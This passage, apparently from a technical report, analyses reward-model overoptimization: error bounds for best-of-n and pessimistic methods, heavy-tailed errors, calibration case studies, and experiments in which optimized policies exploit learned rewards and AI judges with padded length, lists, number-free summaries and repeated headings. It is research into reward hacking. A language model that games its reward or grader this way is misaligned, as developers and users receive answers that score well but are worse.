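average of |e| under π = Σ π(y)|e(y)| = Σ π_ref(y) w(y)|e(y)| ≤ (largest w) × (average of |e| under π_ref).

The only assumption is that the optimized policy never gives an answer the reference policy could not give. The errors can have any size and pattern.

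The bound is easy to apply to best-of-n selection, in which developers draw n answers from the reference policy and return the one with the highest learned reward. An answer y can be returned only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × π_ref(y), so the density ratio is at most n. With n = 16, an average error of 0.05 on the reference policy's answers becomes at most 0.8 on the returned answers.

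The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the reference policy is at most about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), according to the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound, assuming a finite number of possible answers and no ties in reward. The bound is nearly exact when every single answer is unlikely, as with long texts. But if there are only two possible answers, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

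The selected answer's average error can be close to 0.8. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand by 50 and scores the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.05. Best-of-16 then returns an overrated answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and the average error of the answers it selects is 0.79. Errors spread over many answers have a much smaller effect. If the answers are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same average size of 0.05, the selected answer is overrated by only about 0.11 on average.

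The bound can limit the error from an ambiguity that nobody has resolved. In the earlier padding example, optimization under a weak KL penalty raised the share of padded answers, each overrated by 5, from one in a thousand to 96 per cent. With best-of-16, at most 1.6 per cent of answers would be padded, and the average error would be at most 0.08. The developers still wouldn't know the true weight on length, but they would lose little by using the wrong one, like the machine's owner who uses the wrong β but caps effort at 4.

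The same inequality limits the disagreement between two reward functions that both fit the judgments. If they differ by 0.01 on average under the reference policy, they differ by at most 0.16 under best-of-16. If people compare the reference policy's own answers, more data will keep reducing that disagreement, because some of those answers will be padded (about 20 in 10,000 comparisons). Some ambiguity that looks permanent may therefore come from having too little data about rare answers.

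This doesn't help with human bias. In the bound, e is the error relative to the true reward, not to people's judgments, so testing the reward model on more of their choices won't reveal the errors it has learned from them. The bound still holds, but developers don't know the value of e.

### Pessimism

A KL penalty limits the density ratio w only loosely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a penalty that adds the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's density ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

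The chi-squared divergence also gives its own bound on the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π ≤ √C × ε,

where ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy and C is the average of w under π. C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It measures coverage: a low C means that the reference policy often gives the answers that π gives. For best-of-16, C is at most 16, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 becomes at most 0.2. This bound is weaker when a few errors are very large. For the reward model that overrates one answer in a thousand by 50, ε is 1.6 and the bound is 6.3, compared with 0.8 from the density ratio.

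The bound suggests a different target for training. For any positive β, √C × ε is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

true reward of π ≥ learned reward of π − βC/2 − ε²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every policy, so developers who maximize the learned reward minus βC/2 also maximize a lower estimate of the true reward. Researchers call this approach pessimism. It penalizes the policy for giving any answer much more often than the reference policy did, so developers don't need to determine which high-scoring answers are overrated.

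Pessimism comes with a guarantee. Let π* be any policy one might have wanted instead, and C* its coverage coefficient. Applying the inequality to both policies shows that the pessimistic policy's true reward falls short of that of π* by at most

βC* + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C* makes this bound 2ε√C*. If ε is 0.05 and C* is 16, the shortfall is at most 0.4. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy π*, while guarantees for methods without pessimism usually require the data to cover every policy that training might try.

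In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues build this idea into direct preference optimization by changing one line of the method. They prove that, with n comparisons, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n). The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the comparisons are between the reference policy's own answers, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that the language model can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The bound also contains a factor of at least exp(2R), about 22,000 when R is 5, so it is a better guide to how the error shrinks than to how large it is.

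Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the same problem when developers select among a fixed model's answers. They assume rewards between 0 and R. For large enough N, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most a constant times

R × C* × log(R/ε)/N + √N × ε.

More draws make a good answer more likely to appear, which shrinks the first term, but they also make the choice of answer more likely to depend on the reward model's errors, which increases the second. For some problems the shortfall does grow in proportion to √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors, so this increase is not an artefact of the proof. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), while a pessimistic method can achieve order ε. Ignoring constants, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

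Their pessimistic method draws N answers, uses them to set a threshold, and then accepts new draws with a probability proportional to how far their score exceeds the threshold. For a fixed β, its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. Both kinds of pessimistic method need a well-chosen β, and the best value depends on C* and the size of the error, which developers may not know.

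### Heavy-tailed errors

Many developers monitor only the KL divergence, which can falsely reassure them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. The theorem assumes that the reference policy's average learned reward is finite and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

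Suppose that under the reference policy the learned reward averages zero and exceeds any large t with probability 1/t³. Consider a policy that, once in every 100,000 answers, gives one with a learned reward above 1,000,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average learned reward by at least about 10. The reference policy gives such answers with probability 10⁻¹⁸, but because the new policy also gives them rarely, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats.

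If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is this small, so almost all of the apparent gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The example is consistent with the other bounds. Best-of-16 can have a KL divergence about 6,000 times as large as the example's, but its density ratio is at most 16, while the example's ratio is 10¹³ and its C is about 10⁸. A chi-squared penalty would be extremely large for the example's policy. KL divergence averages only the logarithms of the density ratios, so it rises very little when a very rare answer becomes enormously more frequent.

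A KL limit does give protection when errors are light-tailed. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, a policy with KL divergence K from the reference can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). For errors with an average size of 0.05, σ is about 0.063, so a policy with a divergence of 1.84 nats can raise the average by at most 0.12.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the average true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and the result can fail without it. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, and these errors average zero. As the score required of an answer rises, nearly all the answers that reach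 it are middling ones with large errors.

Their measurements give some evidence that reward-model errors are light-tailed. They sampled scores from two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

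The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues consider a bad outcome more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target than when they use a fixed penalty. Developers can remove heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this creates an error if the true reward has heavy tails. For instance, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both fell below the range.

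### The cost of containment

A limit on the density ratio applies to good answers as well as overrated ones. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 solves it at most 1.6 per cent of the time, even with a perfect reward model. The padded answers were equally rare, so the same 1.6 per cent limit applied to them.

Limiting selection loses little when good answers are common. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can beat a single answer from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward used for selection. This ceiling is 94 per cent for n = 16, so moderate selection can achieve a lot if the reference policy is already competent.

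Pessimism has a similar limitation. Suppose the desired policy always gives an expert answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts. Then C* is 1,000,000, and with ε = 0.05 the guarantee allows a shortfall of 100, so the guarantee is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A better algorithm can't remove this dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that for any selection method there are cases, with C* of at least 16, in which the shortfall is at least ε√C*/4. Developers can do better only if they know more about the reward model's errors than their average size.

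Developers who want further improvement can train the model on the selected answers and then select again. Beirami and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 2, Meta's language model, used best-of-n answers to train it further. If a policy reproduced best-of-16 exactly and developers repeated the process, its density ratio relative to the original policy could reach 16³, or 4,096, after three rounds. If the reward model's average error were 0.05 on the original policy's answers, the bound on its average error would rise from 0.8 after one round to about 205 after three. To keep the bound useful, developers would have to measure the error again on the new policy's answers, which requires fresh judgments.

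## Do well-fitted simulators fail outside their data?

The simple machine and the falling ball are invented examples, and anyone inventing an example can make reality differ from the simulator as soon as the data end. People who accept unidentified parameters can fairly ask whether simulators used in practice fail in the same way. Studies of oil reservoirs, the climate and the mirrors used in chipmaking give a partial answer.

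A well-fitted simulator can fail outside its data because its parameters are ambiguous or because it is misspecified. If the parameters are ambiguous, one setting is right, but others fit the data equally well and predict something different elsewhere. Measurements that distinguish these settings will fix the problem. If the simulator is misspecified, no setting is right, and it may still predict badly however precisely its parameters are known.

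### An oil reservoir with no model error

Petroleum engineers calibrate a reservoir simulator by "history matching", which means adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the wells' past oil and water production rates. They then run it forward to forecast production. In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) questioned the common assumptions that a calibrated model will have some predictive ability and that a model without it needs improving.

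Their group at Imperial College London worked with a small simulated reservoir. It has six layers of sand, which alternate between high and low permeability (the ease with which fluid flows through). A well on one side injects water, which pushes oil toward a producing well on the other. A fault in the middle has shifted the layers, so that good sand on one side partly meets poor sand on the other. The size of the shift is called the throw. Erbaş and Christie (2007), in *How Does Sampling Strategy Affect Uncertainty Estimations?*, set out the three unknown parameters:

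| Parameter | Range searched | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Permeability of the good sand (millidarcies) | 100 to 200 | 131.6 |
| Permeability of the poor sand (millidarcies) | 0 to 50 | 1.3 |
| Throw of the fault (feet) | 0 to 60 | 10.4 |

The "measurements" came from the simulator itself, run at the true values, so the simulator had no discrepancy. Three years of oil and water rates served as the history, and the next seven years as the forecast to check. The researchers had results for 159,661 settings spread evenly over the parameter ranges. According to Erbaş and Christie, Carter and colleagues still concluded that the setting that best matched the history was a very poor predictor.

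Erbaş and Christie looked at why. They divided each error by an assumed measurement error of 3 per cent and defined misfit as half the average of the squares. A misfit of 1 therefore means a typical error of about 4 per cent, and 25 means about 21 per cent. When both permeabilities were set to their true values, the throws that matched the history well fell into three separate groups: 7 to 10 feet, 23 to 29 feet, and around 44 feet. Any permeability of the poor sand between 1.3 and 6.8 also matched well when the other two parameters were set to their true values. Some settings fitted the history very closely, but their forecasts diverged from the truth.

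Only part of this ambiguity harmed the forecasts. The settings that forecast well had permeabilities close to the true ones, but their throws varied over the whole range. An engineer who was wrong about the throw by 30 feet could still have forecast production correctly, as Marschak's principle allows, because the forecast did not depend on the throw as it did on the permeabilities.

A cut-off of 25 for a "good" match is generous, and an engineer might well reject a model with errors of 21 per cent. But the divergence also occurred among closer matches. In one search, settings with a history misfit below 5 had forecast misfits mostly between 0 and 26. The effect on total production was smaller than the phrase "very poor predictor" suggests. Across all the runs, the middle 80 per cent of the probability spanned 49,700 barrels, about 6 per cent of the oil recovered.

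Nobody can run a full-sized reservoir simulator 160,000 times, so engineers use search algorithms that look for good matches. Erbaş and Christie compared three searches:

| Search | Runs | Misfit of best match | Width of the forecast range (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 3,522 | 0.95 | 36,100 |
| Neighbourhood algorithm, small | 1,700 | 0.29 | 6,500 |
| Neighbourhood algorithm, large | 3,400 | 0.09 | 36,800 |

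The small neighbourhood search found a better match than the genetic algorithm did, but it missed the region around the true parameters. Its good matches had several distinct settings but happened to give similar forecasts, so its forecast range was less than a seventh as wide as the range from the full set of runs. An engineer with only this search would have had no reason to suspect that the forecast was ambiguous. Even after Erbaş and Christie extended the genetic algorithm to 12,550 runs, its estimated range was still changing, although the model had only three parameters.

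The number of diverging models depended heavily on whether the history included breakthrough, the moment when the injected water first reaches the producing well. Before breakthrough, the well's output contains little information about the paths the water is taking. Erbaş and Christie found the most diverging models when the history stopped before breakthrough, fewer when it stopped at breakthrough, and fewest, though still some, when it continued past it.

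Tabassum Tinni's Imperial College thesis, *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (2020), studied when a good match gives a good forecast. Tinni began with the same fault model, then moved to two-dimensional and three-dimensional reservoirs with randomly varying permeability. Forecasts were generally good when water broke through within the matched period in both the reservoir being imitated and the model. A moderately bad match also sometimes gave a good forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecast went. The successes therefore came from histories that included water breakthrough, on which later production depends, and a low misfit did not make up for its absence.

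These studies isolate ambiguity by using a perfect simulator. Real reservoir models are also misspecified, which can hide the ambiguity. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching*, an article in a petroleum engineers' magazine, shows that fitting a realistic but inaccurate model to a lot of field data can lead engineers to underestimate the uncertainty of their forecasts, as happened with the simple machine. Calibration is still needed. SPE, the professional society of petroleum engineers, has published the view that forecasting without a reasonable match is reckless, even though a good match doesn't ensure a reliable forecast.

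### Climate models that agree about the past

The global warming that a climate model simulates depends heavily on two uncertain quantities, forcing and climate sensitivity. Forcing is the change people have made to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing, while aerosols, fine airborne particles largely from burning fuel, have a negative one because they reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide.

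*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared the forcing and climate sensitivity of a wide range of models that simulated the twentieth century. Total human forcing differed by a factor of two across the models, and those with larger forcing had lower sensitivity. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

A simple energy balance shows how these differences cancel. Schwartz (2012), in *Determination of Earth's Transient and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivities from Observations*, divides the climate system into an upper part, made up of the atmosphere and the upper ocean, and a deep ocean that warms very slowly. Over a few decades,

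warming = F / (λ + κ).

F is the total forcing, λ is the extra heat the planet sends back to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat that flows into the deep ocean for each degree. Doubling carbon dioxide adds a forcing of about 3.7, so the climate sensitivity is 3.7/λ. Schwartz estimated κ at 1.05 from measurements of ocean heat. F and λ remain unknown, and the warming record determines only the combination F/(λ + κ), so a weak forcing with a high sensitivity reproduces the record as well as a strong forcing with a low sensitivity.

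Suppose that greenhouse gases supply a forcing of 2.6 and that the world has warmed by 0.8 degrees, roughly the figures for 2005. Two models that differ only in their aerosols then compare as follows, if one ignores smaller influences:

| | Weak aerosol cooling | Strong aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol forcing | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Total forcing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.6 | 4.5 |
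| Warming if both forcings double | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing doubles and aerosols disappear | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, once the deep ocean has caught up | 3.6 | 6.3 |

If greenhouse gases and aerosols kept growing in the same proportion, the two models would give similar predictions for decades. Their predictions diverge because the proportion changes. Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues point out in *Reply to "Comments on 'Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?'"* (2012) that these aerosols stay in the air for about a week, while the greenhouse gases stay for decades to centuries. When people burn less fuel, the aerosol cooling soon ends but the greenhouse forcing remains. The predictions also diverge in the long run, because the deep ocean stops absorbing heat and the warming then depends on λ alone. In both cases, future warming depends on a different combination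 of the parameters from the one that the past data determined, just as the tax on price did in the example of Marschak's two firms.

Schwartz quantified the ambiguity by combining one record of warming and ocean heat with six published estimates of the forcing, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.1. The resulting sensitivities ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 degrees, with lower forcings giving higher sensitivities. This range matters for policy. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that with a sensitivity of 2 degrees, emissions could continue at the then-current rate for a few decades before the world was committed to 2 degrees of warming, while with a sensitivity of 4.5 degrees, the world had already been committed to that much warming for decades.

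The climate scientists Reto Knutti and Gian-Kasper Plattner had argued that models and observations agree once one takes all the forcings and their uncertainties into account. Schwartz and colleagues replied that this agreement creates false confidence, because some modelling groups had, deliberately or not, chosen aerosol forcings that made their models fit. One would expect such choices to produce Kiehl's correlation, but the correlation isn't evidence of who made them or why. The two sides disagreed less about the trade-off. Knutti and Plattner had quoted an earlier paper led by Knutti that found it impossible at the time to constrain sensitivity strongly, given the uncertainties in forcing, temperature records and ocean models.

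Other evidence has since narrowed the range modestly. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the sensitivity at 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5. In 2021 it kept the central estimate of 3 but gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. It narrowed the range by combining studies of how clouds respond to warming, reconstructions of much colder and warmer climates in the distant past, and a longer record of modern warming. Past climates are useful because the forcings then were in different proportions from those of the twentieth century. Both ends of Schwartz's range, 1.2 and 4.9, fall outside the 2021 likely range, although 4.9 is inside the very likely one.

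Ambiguity is enough to explain the disagreement, since Schwartz kept the equations fixed and changed only the forcing. Climate models are also misspecified, with a well-known weakness in their treatment of clouds, but the comparison doesn't measure how much this adds to the disagreement. Models that disagree about the future are also weaker evidence than a forecast that failed. Still, at most one of two conflicting forecasts can be right, so Kiehl's finding establishes that matching the twentieth century was not enough to make a model's long-range projections trustworthy.

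### Lithography mirrors at high temperature

Li and Xiong report a success in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. Machines that print the most advanced computer chips direct extreme ultraviolet light with mirrors made of many thin layers. Heat makes the layers diffuse into one another, so the mirror reflects less light. Tests at high temperature are expensive and can ruin the samples, so engineers want to predict the results from tests at lower temperatures.

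The simulator is a single formula for a mirror's reflectance as a function of temperature and heating time. It has two unknown physical parameters, which describe how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and how strongly diffusion responds to temperature. It is certainly misspecified, because it omits several features of real mirrors, including uneven layers and abrupt changes as stress is released.

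Li and Xiong begin by comparing each measurement with the simulator's output at many parameter values, not only at the best-fitting one. They write the gap between reality and the simulator run at θ as

gap(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θ_true) + (θ − θ_true)² ω(x, θ).

The function α is the discrepancy that would remain at the true parameter value. The β term approximates the error caused by using a wrong value, and the ω term corrects that approximation when the simulator's output is not linear in θ. Earlier work by Li, Xiong and others had only the first two terms.

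Without restrictions, any value could still be θ_true. Li and Xiong therefore choose one region of conditions for each parameter and assume that they know the average of α over each region, setting it to zero if they have no information. They also assume that the ω term averages to zero over each region and that changing the parameters has distinguishable average effects there. They prove that the data identify θ_true under these assumptions.

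With the default setting, this amounts to assuming that the simulator, at the true parameter values, is right on average in each region. This is a strong assumption, and the simple machine violates it because friction always reduces the output. For measurements between x = 0 and x = 4, the zero-average rule gives an efficiency of 0.575, little better than the least-squares value of 0.565 and well below the true 0.65. A modeller could recover 0.65 only by entering the correct average loss to friction, about 0.15 units of work.

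In a simulated test with 61 measurements, the method's typical error in the parameter was 0.011, compared with 0.54 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan method and 0.80 for L2 calibration. The zero-average assumption was exactly true in that test. In another simulated test it was false, and Li and Xiong varied the assumed total of α over the region from −1 to 1. The estimate stayed close to the true value of 2, which they take as a sign that the method is robust.

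There is reason to doubt this. Their proof implies that, with unlimited data, the estimate would have moved from about 2.3 to 1.3 as the assumed total rose. If it hardly moved, something else in the prior was holding it in place. In every simulated test, the true parameter value also lies exactly in the middle of the range the prior allows, so a method that tended toward the middle for some unrelated reason would look equally accurate. A test with the true value near one end of the range would help settle this.

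The mirror data are a better test, because Li and Xiong did not choose the real curve. They had 100 measurements at temperatures from 250 to 500, fitted five methods to those at 400 and below, and predicted the rest. Reflectance in the simulator can't exceed 0.68.

| Method | Typical error above 400 | Results inside the 90 per cent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
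| Xie and Xu's projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Decomposition without the ω term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Decomposition with the ω term | 0.011 | 100% |

The full decomposition had less than half the error of any other method. The Kennedy–O'Hagan method left both parameters almost undetermined, with nearly flat posterior distributions, yet its errors were moderate and its intervals contained nearly all the results. The methods of Plumlee and of Xie and Xu gave narrow, confident estimates of the parameters, but Plumlee's intervals missed 40 per cent of the results and Xie and Xu's missed all of them. Here, reporting that the parameters were ambiguous did less damage than settling on one value and so hiding the misspecification.

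Li and Xiong suggest that projected calibration failed because it estimates the best-fitting parameter value instead of the true one. This can't be the whole explanation, since Plumlee's method also estimates a best-fitting value and its error was about a fifth as large.

They also regard the result as compelling evidence that recovering the true parameters is the key to extrapolation. But nobody has measured the true parameters of these mirrors, so the only sign that the method found them is that it predicted well. Wrong values can also predict well, as they did for the falling ball.

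The evidence fits equally well with the more modest explanation that the formula stayed close to the mirrors' behaviour up to 500 with the parameters the method chose. It must have done so, because predictions far from the data depend on the simulator alone, and these were good. The constraints may have helped. Li and Xiong set the average discrepancy to zero in two temperature bands, 250 to 375 and 375 to 400, and the upper band lies where the extrapolation begins. A simulator that is about right on average in both bands starts the extrapolation with roughly the correct level and trend.

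That would not have been enough if the layers had suddenly given way at 450, a kind of change the simulator omits. The mirrors evidently declined smoothly enough for the formula to follow them. The company that supplied the measurements had them altered for confidentiality before publication, so it is unclear how closely the published errors match those on the original data. The result covers one material and one split of the data. It shows that a misspecified simulator can extrapolate well when the process it describes still dominates beyond the range of the measurements.

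## What happens when policies are optimized against reward models?

Researchers have measured the gap between learned and true rewards that develops when developers optimize a policy against a reward model. Explaining the gap is harder because at least three causes can produce it.

| Cause | What it means | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The judgments leave the reward undetermined for some answers the policy can give | Reward models that fit the judgments equally well disagree about those answers, and more judgments of the same kind don't help |
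| Too little data | Judgments of the same kind would determine the reward, but there are too few of them | The gap shrinks as judgments accumulate |
| Misspecified target | The judgments, or the formula fitted to them, differ systematically from what developers want | The gap remains even when the judgments cover the policy's own answers |

### Reward models trained from different seeds

If ambiguity matters, reward models that fit the same judgments equally well should score a policy's answers differently once developers have optimized the policy against one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set each copy's initial parameters and sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled data, again changing only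 the seed. This gave them 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used one model to pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored its choice with the others. Reward models from a different copy of T5 scored the chosen answer much lower than the model that picked it did. Models from the same copy also scored it lower, but by less. The gap did not disappear at the largest size. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different copies picked different ones more than half the time.

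As reinforcement learning on the summary task went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

In calibration terms, the early training on web text worked like a prior. The human judgments did not fully determine the reward, and a random seed, which carries no information about what people want, helped determine the rest. This is good evidence that the ambiguity exists in practice and affects which answers a policy gives. But the researchers did not vary the number of judgments; the assistant reward models, for instance, learned from about 22,000 comparisons. The experiment therefore does not show whether the disagreement would fade with more data, such as a million comparisons, or would never fade.

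### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and combined the scores in several ways, such as the mean or the median. Each prompt's scores contain an undetermined constant, which makes the median of several models meaningless, so they added a small penalty during fitting that pulled the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

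A larger T5 reward model served as the judge. Summaries selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat the original policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble built from one copy of T5, and to 90 per cent with an ensemble built from five different copies. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models and rarely with ensembles built from different copies.

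The judge was trained on the same data as the models it judged, so it might have shared their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

Some failures occurred with every ensemble because all the members rewarded them. The assistant policy began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8 per cent in the human data. The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A policy trained to write factually accurate summaries of news articles wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers.

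These failures probably have different causes. A short summary without numbers contains little that could contradict the article, so it scores well for accuracy even if it isn't useful, which suggests that the target was misspecified. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended this preference far beyond the lengths people had seen. Judgments of very long summaries might have corrected this extrapolation.

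The lists are harder to explain. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the raters had no obvious preference for them. Something the reward models shared, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were trained on, may have led them all to favor lists. Disagreement between reward models is evidence of ambiguity, but agreement is only weak evidence against it, because an ensemble can't reveal an ambiguity that all its members resolve in the same way.

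### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier measured the gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of costly human judgments. They treated this model's score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They had the model label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these labels, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

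The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Optimization past the peak is called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α mainly sets how steeply the gain rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods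 that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Ordinary noise would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose that the learned reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that

expected gold reward = learned reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, the expected gold reward rises by half as much as the learned reward. The optimizer's curse makes the learned reward overestimate the gold reward in this case, but raising the learned reward never lowers the expected gold reward. The expected gold reward falls only with other kinds of errors, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that grow on unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues think unfamiliar answers are the main cause.

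The gold reward supplied the labels, so the labels could not differ from it systematically. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore leaves out any mismatch between people's judgments and their real intentions. The remaining explanations are ambiguity, too little data and reward models too small to represent the gold reward.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. At least part of the gap therefore came from having too few comparisons. The experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain with unlimited data.

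Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, and they found weak evidence for this. This need not conflict with the results from different seeds, because most of their data points were averages over several seeds, which would hide disagreement between individual models. Equally accurate reward models could lead to equally good policies on average and still favour different answers. Held-out error might then predict how much optimization will go wrong, but not which answers optimization will favour.

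In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better policy at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### How slowly more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and fitted smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. For each fitted model, they found the n at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold reward on new prompts. The gain at this peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

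Their explanation treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K, its expected gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons provide no information about the others. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), so each additional comparison helps less than the one before. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

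For the smallest reward model, the formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0 per cent for a formula with log M and no square root, and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for this particular formula. Growth was still slow when the researchers added random errors to the labels, so that a third of them contradicted the gold reward.

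The labels came from the gold reward and only the number of comparisons changed, so these results show the effect of too little data. They also show that the distinction between a shortage of data and true ambiguity may matter less in practice than in theory. If a gap would close only after a trillion comparisons, developers have to live with it, just as they would if no amount of data could close it.

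The theory can't represent some important ambiguities, though, because it assumes that one answer's reward carries no information about another's. It therefore has no features, such as length, whose weights might remain undetermined. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judgments, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Rubric rewards and two AI judges

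Some developers now use a language model to grade answers instead of a fitted reward model. This judge checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as satisfied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers, and the stronger model's grade served as the gold score.

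Both scores rose at first. The gold score, which came from the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 per cent. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit.

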